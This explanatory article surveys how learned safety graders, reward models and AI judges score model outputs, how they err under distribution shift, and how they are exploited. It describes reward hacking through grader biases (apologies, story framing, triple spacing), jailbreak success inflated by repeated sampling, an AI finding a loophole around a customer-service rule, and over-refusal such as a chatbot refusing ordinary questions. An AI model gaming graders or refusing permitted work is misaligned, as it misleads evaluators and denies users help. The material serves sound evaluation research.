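# Learned classifiers as AI evaluators: how narrowly they reward and how they are exploited

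## What are learned graders, and how do safety evaluations use them?

A learned grader is a trained model that scores or classifies what another model writes. AI developers and researchers use graders to test whether a system gives dangerous advice, misleads its users or refuses reasonable requests. A test can produce thousands of answers, which would be too expensive for people to read, and no simple program can tell whether a paragraph is dangerous. The grader reads each answer and returns a label or a number, and the evaluation reports the totals.

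Safety tests usually rely on a frozen grader, meaning one whose parameters and instructions stay the same while people test or optimise outputs against it. Freezing the grader means that two models tested a month apart face the same standard, but also that a mistake will recur whenever the same kind of answer comes up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, gives the rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while judgements by AI systems have little noise but more bias. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but leaves the bias in place.

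The grader's number is a proxy score, a stand-in for true quality, which is whatever the grader is meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write both as functions of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$: $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developers actually want and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score they can compute. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to rank answers as $r^*$ would. Nobody observes $r^*$ directly, so researchers estimate it from human labels, from a stronger grader or, in fields like mathematics, from an exact check. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took the stronger grader. They treated a model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences, which let them compute both numbers for every answer. (The large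 model has errors of its own, so strictly speaking their results concern agreement with that model and not with people.)

Suppose a classifier marks a chatbot's answers as safe or harmful, and the chatbot learns to answer everything with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The chatbot gets a perfect safety score but is useless. Whether the classifier has made a mistake depends on what kind of grader it is and what its developers wanted it to measure.

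### Four kinds of grader

A harm classifier sorts text into categories learned from labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (2026), in a survey of such tools, describes Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. It labels prompts and responses "safe" or "unsafe" and names the type of unsafe content. Some classifiers add a middle label, "controversial", according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models. The label is often based on a probability. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses a classifier that returns the probability that an exchange is harmful, and tries cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8. Moving the cut-off changes which answers count as harmful without changing the classifier.

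A reward model gives each answer a single number, and it learns to do so from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

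$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise $-\log P$, averaged over all the pairs. A pair that the model scores the right way round with a lead of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and the same pair scored the wrong way round has a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

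The comparisons also determine what a reward model can learn about polite refusals. If most of the pairs come from harmful requests, the refusal is usually the preferred response, and the reward model has few examples from which to learn that a refusal can be the worse one.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that grades from written instructions, with no special training for the task. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. The instructions require a one-word verdict: UNSAFE if the answer meaningfully assists with harmful content, SAFE if it refuses, whatever the question was, or contains nothing harmful of substance. To close some obvious loopholes, they also count harmful content as UNSAFE when it appears inside fiction or after a disclaimer.

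A rubric verifier checks an answer against a written list of weighted criteria, often one written for that particular prompt. Lambert reproduces ten criteria for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are principles, such as engaging language. The polite refusal would do very badly on this list because it names no artefacts. Another scheme, for science questions, weights good features from 1 to 5 and common pitfalls at −1 or −2. In practice a language model usually does the checking, so rubric verifiers are not sharply distinct from prompted judges.

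### What counts as an error

For a harm classifier, "positive" means flagged as harmful, much as a positive medical test indicates disease. A false positive is a harmless answer that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful answer that it lets through.

Suppose the chatbot, before it started refusing everything, gave 200 answers, of which 20 were harmful. The classifier flags 18 answers: 15 of the harmful ones and 3 harmless ones. The 3 false positives among 180 harmless answers give a false positive rate of 1.7%. The 5 harmful answers it missed, out of 20, give a false negative rate of 25%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful, here 15 of 18, or 83%.

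Precision depends on the model under test as well as on the classifier. If the chatbot improved until only 2 of its 200 answers were harmful, the same classifier with the same two error rates would flag on average 1.5 harmful answers and 3.3 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to about 31%.

Graders that rank answers, such as reward models, have no positives or negatives in this sense. Their basic error is to rank the worse of two answers higher, and the probability of this is called the selection error.

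### Three uses, and the pressure each one creates

Scoring a finished test puts the least pressure on a grader. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an example from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then manually followed up on the transcripts with suspicious scores. Because the transcripts were already written, the grader's mistakes could distort the count but could not affect what the tested models wrote.

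A grader can also steer a search for failures. An attacking program varies a harmful request, the target model answers, and a grader decides whether the attack has worked; the judge in *Risk Under Pressure* runs after every attack step. Here the outputs that people end up looking at depend on the verdicts. A search that stops at the first flagged answer will collect false positives along with real failures. *RSafe* (2025) cites a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on internal English tests, which sounds low. But if errors at that rate struck independently, a search through 50 harmless answers would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. (Errors on near-copies of one prompt are hardly independent, so the true figure could be quite different.)

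The heaviest pressure usually comes from training. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give to each prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This repeats many times. The reference model is the policy as it was before optimisation, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved away from it:

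$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the reference model gave the polite refusal to some prompt 5% of the time and the trained policy always gives it, the sum has a single term, $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0 nats. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to penalise the policy for differing from the reference model. With enough optimisation, the proxy score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

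Best-of-N sampling selects for high grades without training the model. It draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. If a model politely refuses 5% of the time, 100 draws will contain at least one refusal 99.4% of the time. If the classifier rates refusals as the least likely to be harmful, the user will nearly always receive one. The conventional formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 3.6 nats for 100 draws and 8.0 for 8,192, the largest number that Aouad and colleagues tried. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further than best-of-N does.

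*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* uses the same classifier to filter answers, replacing suspect ones with a stock refusal, and to compute the safety statistics. If such a classifier measures the answers that remain after its own filtering, it will find almost nothing wrong with them, because any harmful answer still there is one it failed to catch. The statistics can therefore look excellent however high the false negative rate is.

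Developers also use scores to choose between whole models. They often finish with several candidate versions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a clear lead on a public ranking can determine which one they release. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Variants of one model resemble each other, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries.

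*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 benchmarks, some of which rate the quality of written responses, and estimated that selection inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. This inflation comes from luck in the sample of tasks, so it would occur even with a perfect grader. Selection can also favour models that benefit from the grader's errors. Adding more tasks reduces the luck but not a fixed grader's bias towards one model's style.

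In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat test scores and training rewards as related measurement problems, because selecting by a proxy and optimising against it can both expose where the proxy departs from its target. They do not claim that all such failures have a single cause, which seems right because a lucky draw of test questions and a reward model's bias toward long answers need different remedies.

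### A correct classifier and a useless model

Suppose the chatbot that answers everything with its polite refusal receives 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions. The classifier correctly marks all 200 answers safe, so it has no false positives or false negatives. Its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) because it flagged nothing. Even a panel of careful human readers would agree that none of the answers does any harm, although all 100 ordinary questions went unanswered.

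So the chatbot has not exploited the classifier, if exploitation means raising the score through the grader's errors. The score accurately measures harmlessness. The problem came from using harmlessness as the whole objective, and a more accurate harm classifier would not fix it. But if the developers had meant the score to measure how good an assistant the chatbot is, every "safe" mark on a refused ordinary question would be a grading error.

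Real systems have moved partly in this direction. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training assistants with AI feedback, reports that an earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable query. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers who compared answers, because they rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Lambert gives a later example of a chatbot that declined, on ethical grounds, to tell a user how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). He warns against blaming the training method alone, because the choice of training data and the developers' instructions to the deployed model also contribute.

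The usual safeguard is to measure over-refusal too. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines this as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and reports it alongside the results on harmful requests. A low rate of over-refusal can accompany either strong or weaker results on harmful requests. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Some graders, such as the moderation model WildGuard, separately judge whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Test sets such as XSTest also target over-refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes XSTest as a balanced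 mix of safe and genuinely harmful queries, so a polite refusal would fail the safe half.

Grading errors can also occur when outputs vary widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a test whose rubric gave credit only for refusing a customer's request for a modification outright. Claude found an indirect way to help the customer, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic calls this loophole exploitation in the system card and creative problem solving in its blog post. The rubric was right if the rule was meant to prevent every route to a modification, but if the rule was meant to prevent only direct changes, the rubric marked down a good answer because nobody had anticipated it.

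## Do fixed safety graders stay accurate on unfamiliar outputs?

A published accuracy figure measures how well a grader did on the answers its developers tested it on. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test language models, comes with a classifier for grading the models' answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the classifier's verdicts on 596 answers with the majority vote of three human annotators. The classifier agreed with them 90% of the time. It caught 97% of the harmful answers, and about 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These numbers are respectable, but the 596 answers are the validation set that the classifier's developers put together to check it.

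After training, a fixed grader scores answers that come from newer models, are written in other styles, and often respond to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Statisticians call this change a distribution shift. The grader still applies the rules it learned, which may no longer identify harm.

### Stories and apologies

Even a change of style can make a safety grader less accurate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. Annotators labelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the earlier human labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful.

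The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% of them as stories. ShieldGemma, which already missed half, missed 70% of the stories, and WildGuard went from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories than originals but flagged more of the harmless ones. Bullet points made all four graders slightly more accurate. With only 50 harmful answers in the sample, the HarmBench classifier's jump amounts to 12 answers and WildGuard's to 5, so the sizes are rough. (Deliberate tampering can do far more damage, and some of the modifications that Eiras and colleagues tried made a grader pass every harmful answer.)

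Prompted judges can give undue weight to an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology for being unable to respond. Both versions contain the same harmful content (in the paper's example, tweets asserting that chemtrails are real), so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer, and the largest net preference for the apology was 98%.

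That figure comes from a test in which the two answers differed only in the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, in which the judges compared answers from two different models and all of one model's answers included the apology. The apology then changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the two answers caused shifts of up to 29 points. One judge, Command R, instead marked apologetic answers down. These effects are smaller than 98%, but they can still exceed the gap between two models being ranked.

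The judges agreed with human annotators on 62% to 71% of comparisons, and higher agreement did not reliably come with less sensitivity to apologies. A judge that detects only apologies can still agree with people most of the time if most of the safe answers in a labelled set begin with one. But it can misjudge harmful answers that contain an apology.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged answers

In both of those studies, researchers altered the answers themselves. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, instead examined the outputs that graders have to judge when researchers test whether a model's safety training can withstand hostile prompts. They describe three shifts that occur together in these tests. Hostile prompts can push a model into garbled or otherwise strange text (attack shift). A grader validated on one model's writing has to grade another's (model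 shift). Some subjects are harder to judge than others, since propaganda can be subtler than a description of violence (data shift).

Schwinn and colleagues randomly drew 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's test set and gave them to four models with publicly downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B. They prompted the models in five ways, ranging from repeating the plain request to automatically searching for wording that produces a compliant answer. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and another used a grader's verdicts to guide its search.

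A grader called StrongREJECT then scored every answer between 0 and 1, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, and paying people to confirm thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Annotators judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless recipe for something dangerous still counted as harmful.

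*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports its labelling figures inconsistently. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and had annotators on the platform Labelbox label 4,272 more, for a total of 6,642. One passage gives 6,442, evidently a slip, since the abstract on the ICML conference site also gives 6,642. The text counts 1,437 answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are right and about 22% of the answers were harmful, because the text also says that the number of answers falls from level 1 to level 5, and the top three levels, which count as harmful, could then hold at most 60% of the total.

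StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people judged 78% of them harmless, even under a definition of harm that included instructions that would fail. The labelled answers were not a simple random sample of everything StrongREJECT flagged, since each pairing of model and attack had a minimum of 105, so the remaining 22% is not an estimate of StrongREJECT's general precision. It is still far below the 84% that Gao found for the HarmBench classifier on familiar material.

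Schwinn and colleagues also tested four specialised safety graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, selected so that each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

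A badly placed cut-off can make a grader inaccurate even if its scores are informative. The researchers therefore also computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC does not depend on any cut-off, and 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem.

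Three of these studies include the HarmBench classifier, which allows a rough comparison. Close to half of the answers in each row were harmful, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Answers graded by the HarmBench classifier | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own validation set | Gao | 90% |
| 100 answers from another benchmark | Eiras and colleagues | 83% |
| The same 100, rewritten as news | Eiras and colleagues | 78% |
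| The same 100, rewritten as stories | Eiras and colleagues | 75% |
| Flagged answers from Gemma 27B, plain requests | Schwinn and colleagues | 58% |
| Flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B, plain requests | Schwinn and colleagues | 45% |

### How much of the drop comes from the filter

The results in the last two rows depend heavily on how the researchers chose the answers. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the balanced set, so half of the test consists of answers already known to mislead a grader. The set leaves out the easy cases, especially plain refusals.

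An attack might produce 1,000 answers, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 get past StrongREJECT. If people label only those 100, a second grader that recognises every refusal but judges only 55 of the 100 correctly has an accuracy of 55% on the labelled answers and 95.5% on the whole batch. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in adversarial settings do little better than a coin flip, but in this example that is true only of the labelled answers.

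The hard subset still matters because it affects the attack success rate, the usual measure of an attack. This rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one answer counts as a success. Refusals that every grader recognises never count as successes, so the rate depends on how graders treat the remaining, doubtful answers.

The filter also meant that nobody labelled the answers StrongREJECT scored at 0.5 or below, so a dangerous answer in a style it failed to recognise would be missing from the data. The study can therefore show that false alarms inflate success rates, but not how many successes StrongREJECT missed.

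Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The annotators gave a 3 to an answer with some relevant information and heavy caveats, so it was labeled "harmful". A grader whose developers set a stricter standard for harm would label the same answer safe, which would count as an error. This probably does not explain most of the errors, because the annotators found far fewer harmful answers than StrongREJECT did, but it is a reason not to treat 45% and 55% as very different results.

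The researchers also followed the attacks over time, expecting that a longer search would produce more clearly harmful answers, but human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat. The graders' scores did not rise consistently either, which counts against the idea that the searches were steadily learning the graders' weaknesses, though a success rate can be inflated without such learning. The filter also complicates these results, because it removed most refusals from the early stages and so left less room for later answers to look more harmful.

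### Exploiting a grader by asking many times

As with Llama Guard 3's 4% error rate, a low false positive rate can still make a false alarm likely over a long search. For a rate $f$ and independent errors, the chance of at least one among $K$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

If the false positive rate $f$ is 1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 63% over 100 answers and 99% over 500. To keep that chance at 1% over an attack of 10,000 attempts, the grader would need a false positive rate of about one in a million. Repeated sampling is enough to produce these errors, even without any knowledge of the grader's weaknesses.

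The errors may instead cluster on certain requests. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 20% of harmless answers to 5% of requests and none to the rest, which still averages 1%. Then 100 answers per request would produce false alarms on about 5% of requests instead of 63%. For a given average rate, the formula overestimates this share when error rates vary across requests. It is best treated as a warning about the direction of the error, and measuring its size requires labels.

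*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much repetition can raise the measured success rate. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse). With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their grading methods. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, a crude check that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 50% under a prompted judge, Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written instructions. The answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

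Some of that increase may well be real. If a model complies once in a hundred attempts, repeated attempts are more likely to catch it complying, just as they are more likely to produce a false alarm. A rising success rate could therefore come from a model that sometimes complies, a grader that sometimes raises false alarms, or both. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between graders does not show which one is wrong, and that finding the mistakes would require independent labels for individual answers.

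Translating requests into less widely spoken languages had a success rate of 96% under keyword matching, 63% under a fine-tuned classifier and 3% under the prompted judge. In this case the researchers did read the answers, and 31 of 50 final answers from one model had simply translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than the prompted judge on requests framed as science fiction, where it counted none of 150 cases as successes and the judge counted 56. So no single adjustment for strictness would make the two graders agree.

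*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that are mixed together in these results. The first is that a success rate over 100 attempts and a success rate over one attempt are different quantities, even with a perfect grader, so comparing them is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. The second is that a grader's errors make measurements of either quantity inaccurate. Giving every attack the same number of attempts fixes only the first problem, because attacks can still produce different amounts of the odd text that sets off false alarms.

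### Correcting the success rate

Schwinn and colleagues correct the reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision on that kind of output. In their leading example, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring success. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that the model really complied at least once rises from 22% with one flagged answer to 71% with five and 92% with ten. Flagged answers to the same request tend to be similar, so the true gain is probably smaller.

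Multiplying the reported harm rate by precision corrects only for false alarms. The classifier flagged 18 of the earlier chatbot's 200 answers, so the reported rate is 9%. Multiplying by the precision of 83% gives 7.5%, which is further from the true rate of 10% because the correction removes the 3 false alarms but does not add the 5 missed harms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard formula from 1978 that takes both errors into account:

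$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers the grader flagged, $q_1$ is the share of harmful answers it catches and $q_0$ is the share of harmless answers it passes. For the chatbot, $\hat p$ is 0.09, $q_1$ is 0.75 and $q_0$ is 0.983, so the formula gives 10%.

However, the formula works badly for weak graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If half the outputs in a set are harmful and a grader labels 55% of the set correctly, $q_0+q_1=1.10$. The denominator is then 0.10, so an error of 2 percentage points in the flagged share becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. At the 45% accuracy that the HarmBench classifier had on Llama's flagged answers, the denominator is negative, so every additional flag would lower the estimated amount of harm.

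Both corrections need human labels on outputs similar to those being graded. Precision changes with the proportion of harmful answers, so precision measured on one attack does not carry over to another. The rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ can in principle be used for several models, but only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them. The differences Schwinn and colleagues found between models are evidence against that assumption, at least for hostile prompts.

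Missed harms can also be the larger problem. Gao tried three small general-purpose models as prompted judges on the same 596 answers that the HarmBench classifier handled well. Of the answers they flagged, 81% to 94% were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Success rates based on their judgments were therefore already far too low, and multiplying them by precision would lower them further. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, so better wording might have helped.

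### Errors that graders share

If graders made unrelated mistakes, their disagreements would at least mark the doubtful cases. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a Judge Concordance score. For an answer that a fraction $p$ of the graders call harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With four graders, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. On several kinds of request, the average score was close to 1 even though most of the graders' verdicts were wrong when compared with human verdicts.

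A leave-one-out test shows the same thing more directly. The researchers set one grader aside and measured its accuracy on the answers that all the others had misjudged. If errors were independent, this would match its overall accuracy. Three of the graders, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, correctly judged only 17% to 30% of these answers. On answers that exactly one of the others had judged correctly, the accuracy of the grader set aside was 34% to 45%.

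The researchers built two datasets from these patterns. JudgeStressTest, intended for testing new graders, contains 971 answers on which at most one grader matched the human label. If those answers came from the balanced set of 2,746, they make up 35% of it. Four independent graders with 55% accuracy would produce about 24%. ReliableBench contains only the 41 of 100 kinds of request on which graders did best, which raises average accuracy to 70%.

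The second dataset has drawbacks. Some of the improvement is presumably luck, since the same labels were used to choose the requests and to score them, and at 70% accuracy three verdicts in ten are still wrong. The dataset also makes an evaluation more reliable by leaving out harms that are difficult for graders to judge, so a model that behaved worst on those requests would look better on ReliableBench than it should.

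Shared errors are not peculiar to safety classifiers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine language models from seven developers on a panel, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main tasks asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli measured how far each pair of judges erred on the same items and took the average correlation, $\bar\phi$. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is then

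$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A separate test on choosing the better of two responses also gave about two effective votes. None of these tasks involved safety, and people disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so the correlation could be different for harmful content. But the result makes it less likely that the shared errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were peculiar to four old classifiers.

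### Newer judges

The specialised graders in that audit are built on fairly old language models; the HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Recent general-purpose models may do better. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges by changing answers in some ways that should alter the verdict and others that should not. The judges were fairly reliable on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, but much less reliable when grading student essays from 1 to 6. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes such as extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did.

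Records of AI agents carrying out tasks were harder to grade. The researchers edited 16 such records so that each broke a rule in the grading instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet on this test, caught 11 of them, and the other three judges caught 14 each. On 16 records edited to satisfy the rules, Opus graded 15 correctly and Gemini graded 12 correctly. Opus's errors were therefore mostly missed violations, while Gemini's were mostly false alarms. With samples this small, a gap of three records could easily be due to chance.

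These tests are also much gentler than the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, because the altered answers were readable rewrites, not the strange text that hostile prompts can produce. Each test on the two safety benchmarks used ten answers. A judge that errs on one answer in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. Ten answers are also too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. In a search that draws 100 answers per request, the higher rate gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and the lower rate gives a 1% chance.

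## Do learned graders favour a narrow range of responses?

So far, an error has mostly meant calling a harmful answer safe or a safe answer harmful. But many prompts have several good answers, and a grader can also go wrong by consistently preferring one kind. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time might be equally happy with a river, a thief or a glacier. If a reward model always ranks the river first, its false positive and false negative rates will not show that preference.

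None of these three claims implies the next, though they are easy to confuse: a grader has a bias, it accepts only a few kinds of answer, and models trained on it all write the same thing.

Suppose ten metaphors for time are equally good, but a reward model scores the river metaphor 2.0 and the other nine 1.8. The model's bias towards the river is small, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a lead of 0.2 means winning 55% of comparisons. If a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1.5, all ten pass, so the accepted range (the variety of responses to a prompt that a grader scores highly) is still wide.

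Now suppose the other nine score −2.0, so that only the river passes. The grader accepts a very narrow range, but a model's outputs may still be varied. If the model writes the ten metaphors equally often, best-of-2 sampling returns a river only 19% of the time, while best-of-100 returns one more than 99.99% of the time. The grader is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how hard someone optimises against it.

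Similar outputs do not show that a grader was narrow either, because a model trained on text that often mentions rivers might write about rivers even if no grader was involved.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Researchers already knew that reward models can favour long answers, certain formatting and flattery. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a program to look for biases that nobody had thought of. They ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was then first on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models.

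The program relies on counterfactual pairs, which are answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. To test for a bias towards bold text, the program uses a language model to rewrite an answer once with bold text and once without, changing as little else as possible. Comparing ordinary answers with and without bold text would work less well, because the bold ones might also be longer or better organised.

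The reward model's bias strength for an attribute $A$ is the average difference in score between the two versions:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[R(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-R(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ numbers the pairs for that prompt, and $y_{A=1}$ is the version with the attribute. A second model, the judge, also compares the two versions. Its verdict counts as 1 if it prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average is a win rate:

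$$J(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[J(x,y^{i}_{A=1},y^{i}_{A=0})\right]$$

Wang and colleagues call the attribute a bias if the reward model favours it ($R(A)>0$) but the judge disfavours it ($J(A)<0.5$). For example, score differences of +1.0, +0.6, −0.2 and +0.6 on four pairs would give an $R(A)$ of 0.5. If the judge preferred the version without the attribute in three pairs and called the fourth a tie, $J(A)$ would be 0.125. The attribute would then count as a bias, provided there were enough pairs to rule out chance.

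Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for human judges, so the formulas measure disagreement between two learned graders. The researchers also read the surviving candidates and kept only those that people would find undesirable. The choice of judge hardly matters for an attribute like extra spaces between words. It matters more for one like using terms from cognitive psychology in answers about a model's own consciousness, where the judge's preferences could determine the result.

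The search itself works like selective breeding:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, such as debugging Python code, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers and scores and proposes attributes that seem more common among the high scorers. Its instructions do not mention reward-model biases, because it might then just list the famous ones.
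2. The program groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for each.
3. It keeps the candidates with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$. A language model writes variations on these, and the program measures again.
4. After several rounds, the program tests the survivors on new prompts. Three models from different companies now do the rewriting, in case one of them has a habit that affects the scores, and the significance test becomes stricter to allow for the number of candidates.

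One line of descent began with a single sampled answer that happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Attribute | Reward-model bias | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual from one word to the next | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

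The reward model correctly gave lower scores to responses with the first two attributes. Those attributes presumably survived because the judge rated them so poorly, and two rounds later a variation appeared that raises the reward model's score. Someone listing suspected biases by hand would probably not include triple spacing. The effect also appeared on more than half, but not all, of the conversational topics that called for plain text.

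The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 final candidates from 7 of them. On a held-out test set, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates ranged from harmless habits, such as ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", to more worrying ones, such as responding to requests for help with unethical behaviour by describing the common mistakes that get people caught.

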